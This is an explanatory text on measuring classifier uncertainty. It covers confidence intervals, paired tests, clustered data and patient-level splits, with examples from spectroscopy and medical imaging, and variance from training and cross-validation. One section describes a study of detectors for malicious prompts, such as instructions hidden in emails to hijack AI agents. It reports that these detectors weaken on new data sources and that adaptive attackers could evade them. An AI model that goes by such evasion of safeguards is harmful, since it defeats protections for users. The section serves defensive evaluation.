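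A perfect score on a small test set still leaves considerable uncertainty. With six correct out of six, the lower limit is 0.65, and raising it to 0.95 takes 58 out of 58. Studies in this field typically have between 5 and 25 independent cases per class. In the simulations by Beleites and colleagues, 20 training cells per class were enough to reach a sensitivity of around 0.90 for leukocytes, but demonstrating that the classifier was good took far more cells.

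These counts refer to the denominator. By Whittle and colleagues' formula, the total number of patients needed to measure sensitivity is

N = sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / (fraction diseased × SE²)

where SE is the standard error the testers are aiming for. An interval 0.10 wide around a sensitivity of 0.90 requires about 139 diseased patients. If 40% of patients have the disease, that means testing about 346 people, but if 1% have it, almost 14,000. Testers can avoid this by deliberately recruiting more diseased patients, at the cost of a sample in which the accuracy and predictive values no longer apply to the population. Whittle and colleagues also advise planning for calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, which required more patients than the classification measures in their examples.

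Showing that one classifier is better than another usually takes even more cases. Suppose an improved instrument raises the sensitivity for a type of breast cancer cell from 0.75 to 0.90. Beleites and colleagues calculate that researchers need to test the old and new models on at least 100 cells each to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise (a power of 80%) at the usual 5% significance level. If they test the old model on only 25 cells, the power cannot exceed 62% however many cells they use for the new one, because the old model's sensitivity remains too uncertain.

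### Comparing two classifiers on the same cases

That calculation treats the two tests as separate samples. If both classifiers can be run on the same cases, the comparison is more precise, because an unusually hard sample lowers both scores and affects their difference less. Pairing is impossible when each new measurement requires newly grown cells, as Beleites and colleagues point out, but it is possible whenever the improvement is in the data analysis.

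Here is an invented test of classifiers A and B on the same 200 cases.

| | B correct | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A correct | 168 | 14 | 182 |
| A wrong | 4 | 14 | 18 |
| Total | 172 | 28 | 200 |

Classifier A has an accuracy of 0.91 and classifier B has an accuracy of 0.86. If these scores had come from two separate samples of 200, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.91 × 0.09/200 + 0.86 × 0.14/200) = 0.032. The 95% interval for A's lead would run from −0.01 to 0.11, so B could well be the better classifier.

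McNemar's test uses the pairing by counting only the 18 cases that exactly one classifier got right. The 168 that both got right and the 14 that both got wrong don't show which is better. If A and B were equally accurate, each of the 18 would be as likely to favour A as B, and a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4, in either direction, would occur about 3% of the time. The lead is therefore significant at the 5% level. The paired standard error of the difference is 0.021, and the interval runs from 0.01 to 0.09.

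How much pairing helps depends on how far the classifiers agree. As Miller shows for language models, the variance of the difference is the sum of the two separate variances minus twice their covariance, which is large when both models find the same questions hard. His formula for the number of cases is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × ω² / δ²

where δ is the difference to detect, ω² is the variance of the difference on a single case, and 0.84 corresponds to a power of 80%. For classifiers like A and B, ω² is about 0.09, and detecting a difference of 0.05 would take around 275 shared cases. With separate samples it would take about 635 for each classifier. Smaller differences are much more demanding because δ is squared. In an example that Miller considers reasonable for language models, with ω² = 1/9, a difference of 0.03 requires 969 questions.

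### How often published results fall within the noise

Many published scores come from tests far smaller than these. *Classifier uncertainty* examines 24 classifiers from articles in chemistry, biology and medicine, with test sets of 8 to 350 cases. The 95% intervals for their sensitivity and specificity were often more than 20 percentage points wide and in some cases more than 60. The original authors had calculated confidence intervals for only one of the 24. Four classifiers had a considerable probability of being worse than guessing, although for three of these the original authors had also published an alternative they preferred. The 24 came from a Google Images search for confusion matrices from tests of fewer than 500 cases, so they don't show how common such results are.

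Large test sets have the same problem when the competitors are close. *Classifier uncertainty* also examines a Kaggle machine learning competition in which teams classified images of cells. With about 15,000 test images, the winning entry had a 93% probability of being the most accurate, but the order from fourth place down was considerably uncertain.

Medical imaging has had more systematic surveys. *Confidence intervals uncovered* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2024) reviewed all 221 papers on segmentation (outlining organs or tumours in images) from MICCAI 2023, a leading conference. More than half reported no measure of variability, and only one gave confidence intervals. The team reconstructed the missing intervals for 77 papers by estimating the spread of scores from the mean. The median interval was 0.03 wide, while the median gap between the best method and the runner-up was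 0.01. In 65% of the papers, the runner-up's score lay inside the winner's interval. This is too strict a test of whether one method is better, because the methods usually ran on the same images and the intervals ignore that pairing. The study was meant to assess only how far readers can trust each reported mean.

A follow-up that includes classifiers, *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025), estimated the probability that the runner-up was in truth at least as good as the winner, given the reported scores and test set size. The calculation uses the same four-way table as McNemar's test. The probability can't exceed 50%, which is equivalent to a coin toss. It was above 5% in 86% of the 43 classification papers that reported enough detail, and above 30% in 58% of them. Only 13% of classification papers in the wider survey had tested for statistical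 significance, although more than 80% claimed to outperform earlier methods.

The papers did not report how often both methods were right, so Christodoulou and colleagues had to take this figure from other data. Their conclusion held when they varied the figure over a plausible range, and a simple calculation also supports the conclusion. The median classification paper had 500 test images, and the median lead was 0.01, or five images. If the leading method alone is right on 25 images and the other alone on 20, the standard error of the lead is 6.7 images, more than the lead itself. Christodoulou and colleagues estimate that a test set needs at least eight times as many images, about 4,000, to support a lead of 0.01. In most of these papers the test set was too small to settle whether the claim was true, though a probability above 5% does not make a claim false.

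### Error bars for language models

Developers of language models have often published benchmark scores without error bars. Miller recommends basing error bars on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which the average of many independent values is approximately normally distributed. The standard error is the standard deviation of the question scores divided by the square root of the number of questions. For answers marked right or wrong, this gives the Wald interval. The same formula also covers questions with partial credit, for which the binomial formula tends to give intervals that are too wide. Miller regards the bootstrap as unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the measure is complicated.

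Bowyer and colleagues accept CLT intervals for benchmarks with thousands of questions, but argue that the most informative benchmarks are now much smaller. Expert-written questions are expensive, and one of their examples, a set of competition mathematics problems, has only 15. Large benchmarks often consist of small subtasks that testers should analyse separately. On a real 20-question test of tool use, CLT intervals extended beyond 100% for some models and had zero width for others.

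They also ran simulations, drawing a true accuracy at random between 0 and 1 and generating tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the nominal 95% CLT intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to 95% at every size. When two models answered the same questions, only the Bayesian methods kept their nominal coverage in small tests.

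The design favours the Bayesian intervals because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that these intervals assume, which guarantees them the right average coverage. To check whether this mattered, they also simulated models that were mostly very good or mostly very bad, and the Bayesian intervals generally still did no worse than the CLT intervals. The Wilson interval has no such advantage, and its good results are enough to support the objection for single scores.

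The disagreement is therefore mainly about small tests, but the numbers of correct and incorrect answers are a better guide to whether a test is too small than the number of questions. Bowyer and colleagues decline to name a threshold because it depends on the context. The rule in 37steps is that the normal approximation works if the expected number of mistakes is at least ten, and by symmetry the same applies to correct answers. A model with 900 correct answers out of 1,000 easily meets this condition, but one with 995 has made only five mistakes. The Wald interval for the second model's error rate is 0.06% to 0.94%, while the Wilson interval is 0.21% to 1.17%. On benchmarks where the best models answer almost every question correctly, even 1,000 questions can be too few for Miller's error bars.

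The Wilson interval is adequate at any sample size for a single score from right-or-wrong answers, and it is almost as easy to calculate as the Wald interval, so there is little reason to use Wald. It does not apply to partial credit or to averages over repeated answers. Miller's standard error is the natural choice for those if there are many questions. With few questions, testers can replace 1.96 with the larger factor from Student's t distribution, which allows for the uncertainty in the standard deviation. In André and colleagues' segmentation tests, where each image receives a fractional score, t intervals from ten images had coverage of 92.5%, compared with 88% to 89% for the bootstrap. Miller's paired standard error works well for comparing two models on the same questions if the models disagree on many of them. If they disagree on only a handful, the exact form of McNemar's test or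 a Bayesian analysis of the four-way table is safer.

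## What if several cases share a patient, batch or source?

The intervals in the last section assume that the test cases are independent, but often they are not. A laboratory may record 50 spectra from each patient, and a set of test prompts may include thousands that one team wrote for one project.

Cases that share an origin cause two problems. Test cases from the same patient tend to be right or wrong together, so they carry less information than the same number of unrelated cases, and the random error is larger than the usual formula gives. If a patient has cases in both the training and test sets, the model may rely on features of that patient instead of signs of the disease, and its score then overstates how well it performs on new patients.

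### The effective number of cases

Suppose k patients supply m spectra each, so that n = km. Let ρ be the correlation between the results (1 for right, 0 for wrong) of two spectra from the same patient, which statisticians call the intraclass correlation. Each spectrum adds p(1 − p) to the variance of the number correct, as before. Each also has m − 1 companions from the same patient, and every such pairing adds a covariance of ρp(1 − p). Dividing the total by n² gives

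Var(p̂) = p(1 − p)/n × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ is the design effect. Dividing n by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent cases that would give the same precision. With 20 patients, 50 spectra each and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.5 = 25.5, so the 1,000 spectra give the same precision as about 39 independent cases. At an accuracy of 0.90, the standard error rises from 0.009 to 0.048.

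| ρ | Design effect | Effective cases out of 1,000 | Standard error at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.009 |
| 0.01 | 1.49 | 671 | 0.012 |
| 0.1 | 5.9 | 169 | 0.023 |
| 0.5 | 25.5 | 39 | 0.048 |
| 1 | 50 | 20 | 0.067 |

Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to notice in the data, costs a third of the effective cases.

The correlation ρ is the variance of the patients' individual accuracies divided by p(1 − p). For the last section's model, which was right 99% of the time on half of the patients and 81% on the other half, ρ is 0.0081/0.09 = 0.09. With 50 spectra per patient, the variance of the measured accuracy is then 5.4 times as large as the binomial formula implies. ρ would be 0.5 if accuracy varied more between patients, for instance if the model got every spectrum right for 82% of patients and only 45% of spectra right for the rest.

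Taking more spectra from the same patients soon adds little, because the effective sample size can't exceed k/ρ for k patients. With 20 patients and ρ = 0.5, that limit is 40. One spectrum per patient gives 20 effective cases, ten give 36, and fifty give 39. Adding ten new patients with 50 spectra each raises the 39 to 59.

Unequal numbers of cases per patient reduce the effective sample size further. In health records, the number of measurements usually varies from person to person, according to *Practical Considerations and Applied Examples of Cross-Validation for Model Development and Evaluation*. The formula still holds if m is replaced by the sum of the squared number of cases from each patient, divided by n. If ten patients supply 90 spectra each and ten supply 10 each, this value is 82 instead of 50, and the same 1,000 spectra are equivalent to only 24 independent cases.

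Beleites and colleagues cautiously count independent cases at the highest level of the data, such as patients or culture batches. They calculate the fraction correct from all the spectra but use the number of patients in the formula for the interval, which is equivalent to assuming ρ = 1. For 900 correct spectra out of 1,000 from 20 patients, the 95% Bayesian interval is 0.70 to 0.97, compared with 0.88 to 0.92 if all 1,000 spectra are treated as independent.

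### Intervals from whole patients

Testers who have several patients can estimate the effect from their own results without assuming a value for ρ. Suppose a classifier gets all 50 spectra right for 16 patients and 25 of 50 right for the other four, which makes 900 out of 1,000. For each patient, take the number correct minus the number expected at the overall accuracy, 0.90 × 50 = 45. This gives +5 for 16 patients and −20 for four. The clustered standard error combines these patient totals:

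SE² = k/(k − 1) × (sum of squared patient totals)/n²

Here the sum is 16 × 25 + 4 × 400 = 2,000, and the standard error is 0.046, almost five times the binomial value. When every patient supplies the same number of spectra, the formula reduces to the standard deviation of the patients' accuracies divided by √k.

For the bootstrap, testers likewise draw 20 patients with replacement and keep all of each patient's spectra together. In the example, the middle 95% of the resampled estimates runs from 0.80 to about 0.98. Drawing single spectra would give 0.88 to 0.92, because it removes the correlation within each patient's spectra that the interval should reflect. McNemar's test, which compares two classifiers, treats every disagreement as independent, so with repeated measurements testers should calculate the difference in accuracy for each patient and analyse those differences.

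Both methods become unreliable with few patients. In the population described above, where the model performs poorly on 18% of patients, a sample of five has a 37% chance of including none of them. All the spectra would then be classified correctly, and both the clustered standard error and the patient bootstrap would give an interval of zero width. With 20 patients the chance is about 2%. With k patients, the bootstrap also shrinks the standard error by a factor of √((k − 1)/k), which makes it 11% too small for five patients.

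Student's t distribution corrects for part of the problem. With k − 1 degrees of freedom, the multiplier of 1.96 becomes 2.09 for 20 patients, 2.78 for five and 12.7 for two. No calculation can make up for a type of patient missing from the sample. With only a few patients, Beleites and colleagues' method of counting patients is safer because it gives a wide interval even when every result is correct.

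### Recognising the patient

A wider interval does not correct a score that is too high. Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) give a hypothetical example in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*. A classifier diagnoses Parkinson's disease from walking speed. Two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two patients at 0.6 and 0.2, with ten recordings of each person. If the testers hold out one person at a time, the classifier fails on the slow healthy person and the fast patient, so its accuracy is about 50%. If they split the recordings at random, nine recordings of the slow healthy person may be in the training data, and the classifier can label the tenth correctly because no patient walks at exactly 0.4. Its accuracy is then 100%, although it has only learned to tell four people apart.

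Saeb and colleagues measured the effect on a public data set in which 30 people carried a smartphone while sitting, standing, walking, climbing or descending stairs, and lying down. The classifier identified the activity from 2.56 seconds of motion data, and the data set had 10,299 such records. When they split the records at random, the error rate was about 2%, even with data from only two people. When they kept each person's records together, the error rate was 27% with two people. With 30 people, it was 9% using two-fold cross-validation and about 7% using 30 folds.

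Part of the 27% is real error, because a classifier trained on one person has seen very little variation. To help separate this from the bias, Saeb and colleagues simulated patients and healthy people, trained classifiers on them, and measured the true error on ten further people. Keeping each person's data on one side of the split gave estimates close to the true error, while random splits gave estimates that were far too low. The gap shrank as the number of people grew, because telling 32 people apart is harder than telling four apart, but it did not disappear.

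Saeb and colleagues reviewed studies that predicted clinical outcomes from phones and wearable sensors, and found that almost half used random splits. *Machine Learning Applications to Diffuse Reflectance Spectroscopy in Optical Diagnosis* (2025), a systematic review of diagnosis from light reflected by tissue, found that most studies took several measurements per patient or specimen but did not keep those measurements together on one side of the split.

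### Raman spectra split by cell or by batch

The fall in sensitivity for MCF-7 cells mentioned in the first section comes from an experiment by Beleites and colleagues that shows how large this bias can be. They used 2,549 Raman spectra of single cells in five classes: red blood cells, leukocytes, two breast cancer cell lines (MCF-7 and BT-20) and a leukemia cell line (OCI-AML3). The blood cells came from five donors and the tumour cells from five culture batches. The team measured all the cells over nine days with two lasers of the same model.

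The researchers ran 5-fold cross-validation 100 times with the model that compresses each spectrum to ten numbers. In one version they divided the spectra at random, and in the other they kept all spectra from a donor or batch in the same fold. The table gives the average sensitivity for each class, with the 5th to 95th percentiles over the 100 repetitions in brackets.

| Cell type | Spectra | Split by spectrum | Split by donor or batch |
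|---|---|---|---|
| Red blood cells | 372 | 0.99 (0.96–0.99) | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) |
| Leukocytes | 569 | 0.97 (0.96–0.97) | 0.87 (0.84–0.90) |
| MCF-7 | 558 | 0.91 (0.90–0.92) | 0.31 (0.24–0.42) |
| BT-20 | 532 | 0.75 (0.74–0.76) | 0.38 (0.32–0.45) |
| OCI-AML3 | 518 | 0.89 (0.88–0.90) | 0.30 |

The last entry has no range because the published one, 0.23 to 0.17, contains a misprint.

The bias is smaller when the model can easily classify cases without identifying their origin. Red blood cells have a strong haemoglobin signal, and their score hardly changes. The three tumour lines have no distinguishing bands visible by eye. Each culture contains only one line, so a model that can identify the culture can also identify the class.

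The confusion matrix in the paper's supplement shows how the model performed on new batches. The model assigned 33% of MCF-7 cells to MCF-7, 37% to BT-20 and 30% to OCI-AML3, and the rows for the other two lines look almost the same, as they would if it were guessing among the three. It almost never mistook a tumour cell for a blood cell, however, so an overall accuracy would have hidden its failure to tell the three lines apart. The supplement's 0.33 for MCF-7 differs slightly from the 0.31 in the main table, but this doesn't affect the conclusion.

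The bracketed ranges show how much the score depends on the way the spectra are divided, since each repetition divides the same spectra from the same donors and batches differently. They are easy to misread as confidence intervals, but they contain almost no information about how the score would change with new batches. The range of 0.90 to 0.92 is narrow, yet it lies about 0.6 above the score for new batches. The range of 0.24 to 0.42 is also too narrow. If the five batches are counted as the cases, a 95% Bayesian interval around 0.31 runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.7.

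Raman spectra may still be able to distinguish these cells despite the low scores. Beleites and colleagues describe their model as extremely restrictive and say that recognising tumour cells in blood requires more elaborate ones. Models trained on more than a few batches might also learn which differences persist across batches. The researchers were studying sample size and deliberately treated the spectra as independent to have a large enough data set. They warned that the resulting scores would be heavily overoptimistic for the cell lines in general.

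### Recent spectroscopy studies

Newer studies in the field increasingly split their data by origin. Jafari and Bocklitz (2026), in *Transformer-Based Classification of Bacterial Raman Spectra with LOOCV*, used 5,417 spectra of six bacterial species from nine independent replicates, each a complete repeat of the experiment. They held out one replicate at a time for testing, and chose the model settings by holding out replicates within the training data. Their best model, a transformer (the kind of neural network behind most language models), reached sensitivities of 79% to 97% depending on the species.

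Jafari and Bocklitz also compared models at the level of replicates, testing significance on nine average sensitivities per model rather than 5,417 separate answers. The transformer beat each of six conventional methods, with p-values between 0.002 and 0.025. Nine replicates were enough to detect a consistent advantage, but they could not have supported a much stronger claim, because 0.002 is the lowest p-value a one-sided test of this kind can give with nine pairs.

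*RamanBench* (Koddenbrock, Lange and colleagues, 2026) assembled 77 Raman data sets, with 325,862 spectra in total, and compared 28 models on them. Where a data set has known groups, the software keeps each group on one side of an 80/20 split. Otherwise, it splits at random. Some of the data sets are also related to each other because they are variants of a single experiment, such as the same substances measured on eight instruments, so Koddenbrock and colleagues recalculated the ranking with whole experiments, and then whole application areas, as the units. The leading group of models stayed the same.

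Splitting by patient often shows how few patients a dataset contains. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization (SAM) Improves Classification Accuracy of Bacterial Raman Spectral Data* (2026) used clinical spectra from five patients for each type of infection, training on four and testing on the fifth to imitate clinical use. This split prevents the model from raising its score by recognizing patients from the training set, but one test patient per type provides very little information about how the model will perform on the next patient.

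The split can also change which model looks best. Passos (2026), in *Convolutional Neural Networks in Vis-NIR Chemometrics*, reviews neural networks for near-infrared spectra, which people use to estimate properties such as the sugar content of fruit. Fruit picked in the same orchard in the same week shares ripeness and temperature history, and networks that exploit such similarities score better on a random split. Passos argues that this may explain why some papers find deep networks outperform older methods and others find the opposite. He cites a study in which tuning on data blocked by time led to different network designs from tuning on random splits. The explanation is plausible, but the review gives examples and doesn't measure how much of the disagreement is due to the splits.

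### Malicious prompts from held-out data sets

The shared origin can also be a data set. Developers of AI agents use classifiers to detect malicious prompts, such as instructions hidden in an email to hijack an agent. They usually train and test these classifiers on a mixture of public data sets. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) collected about 105,000 prompts from 18 data sets and merged two closely related ones. His main classifier was a logistic regression whose inputs were a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes a prompt.

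In ordinary 5-fold cross-validation, the classifier based on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.996. When Fomin held out each data set in turn and trained on the others, the AUC fell to 0.912. With three other language models, the drop was between 8.0 and 16.5 percentage points. The official test sets that come with some of the data did not show this drop. The AUC on them was 0.997, because their prompts came from the same sources as the training prompts.

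Six of the 17 data sets contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a classifier can label those prompts correctly just by recognising the data set. A second classifier could identify a prompt's data set with 96.6% accuracy. Accuracy also fell when data sets with both kinds of prompt were held out of training. On one that is half malicious, it fell from 94.5% on the data set's own test set to 69.1% when the whole data set was held out. On another, it fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%.

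Recognition of the data sets may not account for the whole drop. Holding out a data set also removes its kinds of attack from the training data, which makes the task harder even for a classifier that doesn't recognize data sets. When Fomin removed 14 features that seemed to depend on particular data sets, the AUC changed by only 0.1 points, and he does not claim that such shortcuts cause the gap. Whatever the cause, 0.912 is the better estimate of how the classifier will do on a new source of prompts. That estimate applies only to sources like these 17, and attackers who adapt to the classifier could do much better against it.

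Fomin's 95% interval for the 0.912 is 0.911 to 0.915. It is calculated as if the 105,034 prompts were independent, even though the study splits them by data set. Accuracy on the held-out data sets ranged from 42.8% to 99.6%, with an average of 80.6% and a standard deviation of 16.4 points. Treating the 17 data sets as the cases gives a standard error of 4.0 points and a 95% interval of about 72% to 89% for the average accuracy. A binomial interval based on the number of prompts would extend only about a quarter of a point either side of that average. Even the wider interval is a rough guide, because Fomin chose the data sets rather than drawing them at random from all possible sources.

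### When a random split is right

Little, who reviewed Saeb and colleagues' paper, objected to their advice to keep each person's records together. The exchange appeared as Little, Varoquaux and colleagues (2017), *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies*. Little argued that cross-validation requires training and test data from the same distribution, and that holding out a whole person violates this when people differ strongly. A model may then do badly because its training data lack an essential part of the pattern, which could also explain the higher error rates. He also pointed out that holding out people does not remove other confounders. If all the healthy participants are younger than the patients, a classifier can still succeed by detecting age.

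Little supported his case with voice recordings from people with Parkinson's disease, in which successive recordings of the same person were almost uncorrelated. This is weak evidence of independence, because correlation between successive recordings measures variation around a person's own average, whereas ρ reflects how far that average lies from everyone else's. In the same data, the distribution of the feature he plotted differed significantly between each person and the others, and ρ can be large when that happens.

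The disagreement is mostly about whom the classifier will make predictions for. In Little's statistical model, every record is an independent draw from a mixture of people, and future records come from the same mixture, so a random split is correct. Saeb and colleagues wanted to diagnose people who are not in the data, and they note in their reply that a random split would let a classifier diagnose Parkinson's disease from the length of people's noses. Varoquaux, another reviewer, stated the distinction formally. If the aim is to predict for new people, the expected error is an average over people, and all of a person's data must be on the same side of the split. If the aim is to predict a known person's future, the expected error is conditional on that person, whose data should appear on both sides.

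Little's point about missing patterns still holds in a narrower form. If the training set has only a few people, testing on new people gives a fair score for a model trained on those few, but probably too low a score for a model trained on many.

The right split therefore depends on which origins will be new when the classifier is in use.

| Cases met in use | How to split |
|---|---|
| More cells from the same culture batches | At random |
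| Later measurements of the same patients | By date, with earlier data for training |
| New patients at the same hospital | By patient |
| Patients at new hospitals | By hospital |
| Prompts from new sources | By data set |

A random split is appropriate when a team labels 1,000 randomly chosen images from a fixed archive and wants a classifier to label the rest. The remaining images come from the same patients and scanners, so the classifier can legitimately benefit from recognising them. The same applies to the remaining pixels of the June 2020 image in Bilson and colleagues' satellite study. A random split is wrong when the classifier will be used on later measurements of the same patients because, as Saeb and colleagues point out, it would let the model use a patient's future condition to predict an earlier one.

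When calculating random error, the unit to count is the one that will be new when the classifier is used, such as the patient or the hospital. A developer who tests a classifier on 5,000 patients from two new hospitals has only two independent cases for the claim that it works at new hospitals.

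## How much random error comes from training and data splitting?

The intervals in the last two sections account for the random draw of test cases but treat the trained model as fixed. For a claim about a learning method, the random error also includes variation between training runs. This variation comes from the training data and, in many algorithms, from random numbers such as a neural network's starting weights, which change with the random seed.

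### Test noise and training variance

Let a be the true accuracy of the model from one training run, and suppose testers try the model on n independent cases that played no part in training. The law of total variance splits the variance of the observed accuracy p̂ into two parts:

Var(p̂) = E[a(1 − a)/n] + Var(a)

The first part is the average noise from sampling test cases. The second is the variance of true accuracy across training sets and seeds, which adding test cases does not reduce. If the mean of a is p, then E[a(1 − a)] equals p(1 − p) − Var(a), so both parts are easy to calculate. The table assumes an average accuracy of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.02 between training runs.

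| Test cases | Standard error from testing | Standard deviation from training | Combined | Share of variance from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.060 | 0.020 | 0.063 | 10% |
| 100 | 0.030 | 0.020 | 0.036 | 31% |
| 1,000 | 0.009 | 0.020 | 0.022 | 82% |
| 10,000 | 0.003 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 98% |

Training and test sampling contribute equal variance at 224 test cases. With 25 cases, ignoring the training variance makes little difference. With 10,000, the usual interval extends about 0.006 either side of the score, which is right for the finished model but far too narrow for the training method.

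### Model instability in simulated spectra

In a small real data set, the two sources are hard to separate because every score contains both. Beleites and colleagues separated them by simulation. They calculated the average spectrum and covariance matrix of each of their five cell types, then drew artificial spectra from normal distributions with those means and covariances. They generated 100 small data sets of 25 spectra per class, plus a test set with tens of thousands of spectra per class, which is large enough to keep the standard error of a sensitivity below 0.004.

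One study ran 5-fold cross-validation 100 times on a small data set and tested the same surrogate models both on the few spectra held out in each fold and on a large test set. On the large test set, nearly all the spread between models comes from model instability, meaning that the predictions change when a few training cases change. The scores on the held-out spectra also include noise from testing on at most 25 spectra per class.

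The test noise was by far the larger of the two. One simulated data set happened to produce exceptionally good models for leukocytes when it had only 4 to 10 training spectra. Cross-validation did not detect this, and its estimates dipped twice in that range. For the difficult BT-20 cells, the cross-validation score went up and down as the data set grew one case at a time. This result depends partly on the classifier. Beleites and colleagues chose one that compresses the spectra because models that use every wavelength directly are much less stable.

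The spread between repetitions of cross-validation can be zero even when the score is uncertain. Suppose a perfectly stable classifier gets 18 of 20 patients right. It gets the same two wrong however the patients are divided into folds, so every repetition gives 0.90. The Wilson interval for 18 out of 20 still runs from 0.70 to 0.97, because another 20 patients might have included none that the classifier gets wrong, or five.

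### When the training sample dominates

An older rule in pattern recognition is that most of the variance comes from the test sample. *Assessment of Multiple-Biomarker Classifiers* traces the rule to Fukunaga's textbook and explains that it is narrow because Fukunaga analysed classifiers close to the Bayes classifier, the best possible one for a given problem. Performance peaks there, so a small error in the model's parameters barely changes it. With N training cases, parameter errors are typically of size 1/√N. Near the peak, the loss of performance is proportional to the square of these errors, so it shrinks as 1/N and its variance as 1/N². Away from the peak, the change in performance is proportional to the parameter error itself, so its variance shrinks only as 1/N. The variance from the test sample likewise shrinks as one over the number of test cases.

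Classifiers with many inputs and few training cases are usually far from the peak. Bates and colleagues proved a related result for least-squares regression. The variance of the finished model's true error shrinks only as 1/n when the number of features grows in proportion to the number of cases n, but it shrinks faster and soon becomes negligible when the number of features is fixed.

Beiden, Maloof and Wagner (2003), in *A general model for finite-sample effects in training and testing*, simulated several problems from computer-aided diagnosis. They concluded that when researchers compare algorithms, the training sample is more often the dominant source of uncertainty. They also found that earlier analyses had neglected important interaction terms, which arise because a particular training set affects some test cases more than others. Chen, Yousef and colleagues (2012), in *Uncertainty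 estimation with a finite dataset in the assessment of classification models*, measured how much the AUC varied due to training and due to testing, using gene-expression data from patients with breast cancer, multiple myeloma and neuroblastoma. The two amounts were of the same order.

Training variation matters especially in comparisons, because much of the test noise cancels when both algorithms are tested on the same cases. In the earlier example, classifiers A and B had accuracies of 0.91 and 0.86 on 200 shared cases, and the paired standard error of the difference was 0.021. Suppose each algorithm's true accuracy varies independently between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.02. The true difference then has a standard deviation of 0.028, which raises the combined standard error to 0.035. A's lead of 0.05 is significant when comparing the two trained classifiers, but it is only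 1.4 standard errors when comparing the algorithms.

*Crossing the Validation Crisis* (Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau, 2026) lists several causes of training variance in modern machine learning: the order of the training samples, the starting weights, the tuning of settings and, above all, the way researchers split the data. It takes this from *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier and colleagues, 2021).

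A comparison of the language models BERT and XLM-RoBERTa shows how misleading a single training run can be. Both were trained on 3,000 Yelp reviews to predict star ratings, and the experiment was repeated 50 times. BERT had slightly higher average accuracy because XLM-RoBERTa occasionally failed to learn and scored very badly. But XLM-RoBERTa did better in most single runs, so a single split put BERT ahead in only 24% of the experiments. A larger test set did not help (BERT came out ahead in at most 18%), because the failures happen in training. Averaging over 20 splits put BERT ahead in 56% of the experiments, only slightly above chance.

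### The variance of an average over splits

Researchers with one data set can average over several random splits, training and testing a new model each time. Let σ² be the variance of the score from a single split and τ the covariance between the scores from two splits. The sum of K scores contains K variances and K(K − 1) covariances, and dividing by K² gives the variance of the average:

σ²/K + τ(K − 1)/K

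As K grows, the first term vanishes and the second approaches τ. Extra splits of the same data set therefore can't replace a new data set, just as extra spectra from one patient can't replace a new patient.

Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error* (2003), suggested approximating τ by σ² times the share of the data used for testing. This is exact if the choice of training set doesn't affect the results, because two scores then vary together only through the cases their test sets share. Two random test sets that each contain 20% of the data share 20% of their cases on average, so the variance is σ²(0.2 + 0.8/K). The table applies this formula to 100 independent cases and an accuracy of 0.90, with 20 cases in each test set.

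| Random splits | Variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | σ² | 0.067 |
| 5 | 0.36σ² | 0.040 |
| 20 | 0.24σ² | 0.033 |
| 100 | 0.21σ² | 0.031 |
| No limit | 0.20σ² | 0.030 |

The limit of 0.030 is the binomial standard error for 100 test cases. For a perfectly stable model, endless repeated splitting gives the same precision as testing once on every case in the data set. Ordinary 5-fold cross-validation reaches that precision in a single round, because its five test sets together contain each case exactly once.

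### Correlated folds and intervals that are too narrow

Real models depend on their training data, so fold scores are correlated even when the test sets don't overlap. In 5-fold cross-validation, any two training sets share three quarters of their cases, so many of the same chance features of the data affect both models. Each case also appears in the test set for one fold and in the training sets for the other four.

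The usual interval for a cross-validation score ignores this and treats the n results as independent. Let v be the variance of a single result, c₁ the covariance of two results from the same fold, c₂ the covariance of two results from different folds, and m the number of cases in a fold. The variance of the average is then

[v + (m − 1)c₁ + (n − m)c₂]/n

whereas the usual formula gives v/n. Small covariances matter because there are so many pairs. With 100 cases in ten folds and an accuracy of 0.90, v is 0.09, and a covariance of only 0.001 between folds adds another 0.09, which doubles the variance.

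Testers can't simply estimate the covariances from their results and correct the formula. Bengio and Grandvalet proved in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation* (2004) that no calculation from the errors of a single run gives an unbiased estimate of the variance for every possible distribution of the data. To estimate c₂, one could average the products of pairs of errors from different folds, but the expected value of that average is c₂ + μ², where μ is the expected error. Removing μ² requires an unbiased estimate of it, which would need a pair of independent errors, and every pair in the run is correlated by an unknown amount. The theorem does not rule out estimates with a small bias, estimates that rest on extra assumptions, or procedures that use more than a single run.

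Bates and colleagues simulated data sets of 90 cases with 1,000 features, only four of which carried any information about the class, and classified the cases with a penalised logistic regression. The usual 90% interval from 10-fold cross-validation missed the true error 31% of the time instead of 10%. The estimated variance was too small by a factor of 2.65, so the intervals needed to be about 1.6 times as wide. On an easier problem with 100 cases and 20 features, the intervals missed the method's average error 12% to 17% of the time, depending on how well the features separated the classes.

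Their remedy is a form of nested cross-validation. The testers set one of ten folds aside and cross-validate on the other nine, which gives an estimate of the error. They then train a model on all nine and test it on the fold they set aside. On average, the squared gap between the two figures equals the squared error of the cross-validation estimate plus the noise from testing on one fold. The scatter of results within that fold shows how large the noise is, so the testers can subtract it and average what remains over many random divisions of the data. (Researchers also use the name "nested cross-validation" for a method of tuning models, which has a different purpose.)

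With this procedure, the intervals missed the average error 5% to 7% of the time in the easier problem and 14% of the time in the one with 90 cases and 1,000 features. The published algorithm trains 100 models for every division into ten folds, and Bates and colleagues used 200 divisions. That much computation is practical for logistic regression but rarely for a large neural network.

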